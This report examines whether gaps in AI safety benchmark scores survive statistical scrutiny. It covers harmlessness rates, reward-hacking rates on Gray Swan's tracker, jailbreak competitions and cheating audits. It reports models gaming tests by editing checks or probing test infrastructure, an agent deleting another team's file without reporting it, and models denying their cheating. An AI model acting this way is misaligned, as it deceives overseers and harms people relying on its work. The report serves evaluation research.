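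Earlier cards have similar wording. Anthropic described Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on harmlessness. It then found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, although the system prompt used on claude.ai improved the results. Small drops can add up even if each is within the margin of error. Four successive 0.3-point drops in the score would raise the failure rate from 0.8% to 2.0%. A developer can check for this by testing the newest model against one from several releases earlier, using the same prompts and judge.

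Scores copied from old cards can't be used for that comparison, because the tests change. *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a harmless rate of 97.84%, 1.4 points below Opus 4.6, which means it was flagged almost three times as often. The card added illegal and controlled substances as a category, so the comparison is fair only if Opus 4.6 answered the new prompts too. Even on the same prompts, the grader could produce the whole gap if its false-alarm rate were 1.4 points higher for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4.6.

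Harder requests would make such small differences easier to study. A card Anthropic published in early 2026 already had an experimental section with more difficult harmful requests.

### Three models at 99%

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all scored 99% on its test of political even-handedness. A score rounded to 99% can be anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, so one of the three could fail up to three times as often as another.

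The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, reports that it could not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or an interval for Anthropic's 99% even-handedness score (*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It*, 2026). The site ran its own small test, giving four models 36 pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing from opposite political sides. A judge from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs.

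These results neither confirm nor contradict the 99%. The exact 95% interval is 81% to 99.3% for 34 out of 36, and 90% to 100% for 36 out of 36. The Stochastic Parrot also notes that its test differs in design from Anthropic's. When it repeated prompts, it found stronger evidence of uneven answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from the one Claude pair it retested. But a handful of prompts chosen for retesting can't establish a general difference between the models.

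### Gray Swan's cheating scores

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tests several developers' models in the same way. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark for reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

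The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and each variant of a scenario runs five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs, each worth 0.8 percentage points. GPT-6.2 Sol's score of 1.1% isn't a multiple of 0.8, so some scenarios must have a different number of runs.

The number of scenarios matters more than the number of runs, because Gray Swan averages over scenarios:

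score = sum of the cheating rates in the 25 scenarios ÷ 25

One scenario can therefore add at most 4 points to a model's score, however many times it is run. Given this limit, the next table shows the fewest scenarios that could account for each gap.

| Models compared | Gap | Fewest scenarios that could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.3 points | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 3.3 points | 1 |
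| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 3.9 points | 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 7.2 points | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 | 10.0 points | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.8 points | 14 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 could disappear if Gray Swan dropped one scenario. Suppose Fable cheated in every run of one scenario and hardly ever in the others, while Astra cheated in a fifth of the runs of a different scenario. Without the scenario where Fable always cheated, Fable would score 0.1% and Astra 0.8%, so their order would reverse. If Fable instead cheated occasionally in ten scenarios and Astra in only one other scenario, the evidence for Astra's lead would be much stronger. A sign test, which counts how many scenarios favour each model, would then give p = 0.01.

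The low scores are uncertain. The only published interval among Faisal's figures, for Claude Opus 5.5, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% is just below that range, but it is uncertain too. The gap between the two models is about 1.8 standard errors (p between 0.05 and 0.1), assuming that the interval is a 95% interval, the models' errors are independent, and all of Astra's cheating came from one scenario. Astra also has the best score of 20 models, and the top score in a group that size is usually partly luck.

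Opus 5.5's improvement on Opus 5, from 14.1% to 4.1%, is more convincing. If the interval for Opus 5 is wider by the amount expected from its higher score, the gap is about three standard errors. In the worst case, where Opus 5 always cheated in some scenarios and never in the rest, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors.

Anthropic's own results point in the same direction. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the model is much less likely than recent ones to act outside the boundaries it has been given. It also had the best results of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which has roughly 2,000 scenarios according to Franzen (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*. Gray Swan's test covers different behaviour, so its result isn't an exact replication, but a bias in one organisation's scenarios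 or judge would be unlikely to explain both results.

The gap between Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't depend on such details. To score 62.8%, Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios. Even if each model either always or never cheated in a given scenario, the gap would be almost five standard errors. It would still be more than three standard errors if we treated the 11 environments as the independent units, with equal weights and the same all-or-nothing behaviour.

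Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest (best) scores, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored worse than Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, which would let outsiders check whether a lead comes from one environment or several. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to developers.

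### Smaller gaps on the same tracker

Gray Swan also measures how often a single attempt to get round a model's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, gets the model to help with weapons. For chemical weapons, the rates are 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, they are 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%.

Astra is ahead of Sol on both weapons tests and on cheating. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because if the models were equally safe and the three results were independent, one model would lead on all three a quarter of the time by chance. A judge slightly more lenient with Astra's style could also favor Astra on both weapons tests.

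Very large samples don't remove these problems. In November 2026, people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models in one of Gray Swan's public competitions. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%. At the average of about 219,000 attempts per model, the usual formula would give Terra a margin of error of ±0.02 percentage points.

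That margin would be far too narrow. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Someone who finds a trick that works can repeat it many times, so the attempts are not independent. Resampling whole participants would give a more realistic interval. The difference between the hardest and easiest models to break is still large. But two models a few tenths of a point apart could swap ranks if a few skilled attackers spent their time differently or the judge made slightly more mistakes on one of them.

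### Deciding what counts as cheating

One of Gray Swan's scenarios asks an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. In an example Faisal describes, the agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Gray Swan counts overstepping like this as reward hacking, but another tester might call it carelessness. If a model did this in every run, the choice of label would change its score by 4 points, more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

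Audits of cheating on cybersecurity tests have found very different rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) cites an audit by NIST, the US standards agency, that found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The paper's own test of 22 models found cheating in 37.1% of passes when the prompt didn't forbid it.

These figures have different denominators. The 22 models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, so 37.1% of passes is about 15% of all runs, still about 50 times NIST's figure. Differences in models and set-ups must explain part of the gap. How hard the auditors looked and which shortcuts they counted as cheating may explain another part.

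The same study shows why an average can be reliable when results for single models are not. It used 23 tasks and three prompts, and its 1,518 audited runs work out to one for each combination of model, task and prompt. Warnings cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, a drop too large to be explained by a few unlucky runs. But for four models, a warning reportedly increased cheating. With one run per task under each prompt, McNemar's test can't confirm such an increase for a single model unless the result changed on at least six of the 23 tasks. If all six changed for the worse, that model's cheating rate would rise by 26 points.

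Prompts can also change how easy cheating is to detect. Under the strictest prompt, the models shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure. If auditors miss probing more often than web searches, some of the measured improvement comes from a lower detection rate. Missed cases matter more here than near the ceiling, because a third of runs involve cheating.

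An agent's own account is a poor substitute for checking what it did. The UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. A judge that relied on such accounts would favour the models best at hiding what they had done. Forkast, a news site, reports that the evaluator METR found a higher detected cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had previously tested. A higher detected rate may mean that a model cheats more openly rather than more often.

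Testers can rely less on the judge by building checks into the task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by editing the files that checked their work. It used hidden tests, an AI judge and a check for edited files to detect cheating, then compared the results with human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little.

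*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in its tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This should nearly eliminate false alarms about the planted loopholes. But the method can miss other forms of cheating, so a low score shows only that a model rarely used the planted ones.

### A gap too wide for plausible grading error

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models truly failed 8.5% of the time, Astra's measured rate, the judge could produce this gap only by wrongly flagging Sol's safe responses at a rate about 36 points higher than Astra's. That difference is far larger than the style effects measured in earlier experiments, and judges tend to agree on a question as simple as whether a model refused.

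Chance is just as unlikely an explanation, because the gap would be 3.6 standard errors even with only 40 independent requests. The gap would be much less certain if the set consisted of a few jailbreaks repeated in hundreds of versions, because the newer model might just have learned to recognise those few. OpenAI says it used new training techniques to make Astra more robust, so the best check would be new attacks that played no part in training.

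A higher refusal rate could also mean that Astra refuses more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. OpenAI says Astra handles unsafe requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones, but these claims concern a different set of requests, drawn from real use and from people trying to provoke the model. A user who wants help with legitimate security work would need to know how often Astra refuses both harmful and harmless security requests.

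The jailbreak result also has a limited scope. OpenAI warns in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The warning is about the company's alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour by the model itself, but it applies equally to a perfect score on jailbreaks.

### What happens when someone grades again

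The most direct way to check whether grading error explains a gap is to regrade the same responses with a different grader. Three comparisons described earlier did this, all with older models. Claude Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks, the order of GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 was unstable, and OpenAI's o1 stayed ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a margin well within chance. Three cases are too few to estimate how often regrading changes a ranking, especially since researchers may publish such comparisons because the result is surprising. Only the o1 comparison used human verdicts. In that comparison, one laboratory tested another's model, and the automated judge's error favoured the laboratory that ran the test.

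Human graders don't settle every comparison either. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. In an exercise described in its system card, teams used the model for scientific work, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Nobody tested that estimate by doing the work, and it could rise because the teams were more skilled or chose more ambitious projects. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the figures in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and asks Anthropic to make clear what result would have triggered its next risk threshold. Setting a threshold in advance would at least prevent a developer from deciding afterwards that an increase was too small to matter.

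Outsiders can regrade responses only if they can see them. SWE-bench, a test of whether agents can fix real software bugs, publishes logs of what the agents did. NIST notes that when people discovered that agents could exploit a project's version history, they could use the logs to assess how this had affected the leaderboard. For tests that must stay private, NIST suggests sharing data on a representative subset of tasks. NIST's own evaluators couldn't read every log themselves, so they used AI reviewers to help search for cheating. Comparisons based on these reviewers' flags need the same checks as those based on other judges.

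### Which gaps survive

In the next table, a gap survives if neither chance nor a plausible difference in false-alarm rates could explain it. The middle column shows how much the false-alarm rates of two equally safe models would have to differ to produce the whole gap, assuming that both models' true failure rate equals the better model's measured rate.

| Comparison | False-alarm difference needed | Result |
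|---|---|---|
| Cheating: Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60 points | Survives |
| Cyber jailbreaks: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 points | Survives, for the kinds of attack tested |
| Cheating: Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 | 10 points | Probably survives; the results for each scenario would confirm it |
| Cheating: GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 7.3 points | Uncertain, because two scenarios could produce it |
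| Harmless responses: Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview | 1.4 points | Uncertain, because of the grader and the changed test |
| Harmless responses: Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 | 0.8 to 1.8 points | Beyond chance, but uncertain because of the grader |
| Harmless responses: Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Depends on the size of the drop | Can't be judged from a verbal summary |
| Cheating: Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1 points | Doesn't survive |
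| Cheating: GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 3.3 points | Doesn't survive |
| Cheating: GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.3 points | Doesn't survive |

The last three gaps may still reflect real differences. GPT-6.2 Astra may well cheat less than Claude Fable 5.2, but the headline scores aren't strong enough evidence to show it. More runs of the same 25 scenarios would help only a little, since most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of scenarios.

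Some small gaps are real, such as the 0.79-point drop in accuracy mentioned earlier. That test had an answer key, so a judge's opinion of each model's style couldn't affect the scores. Opus 4.1's improvement on Opus 4 may well be a real safety gap too. If both models gave about 5,600 responses, Opus 4.1 received about 70 flags and Opus 4 between 110 and 170. People who didn't know which model wrote each response could read all the flagged responses and a random sample of the passes in a few days.
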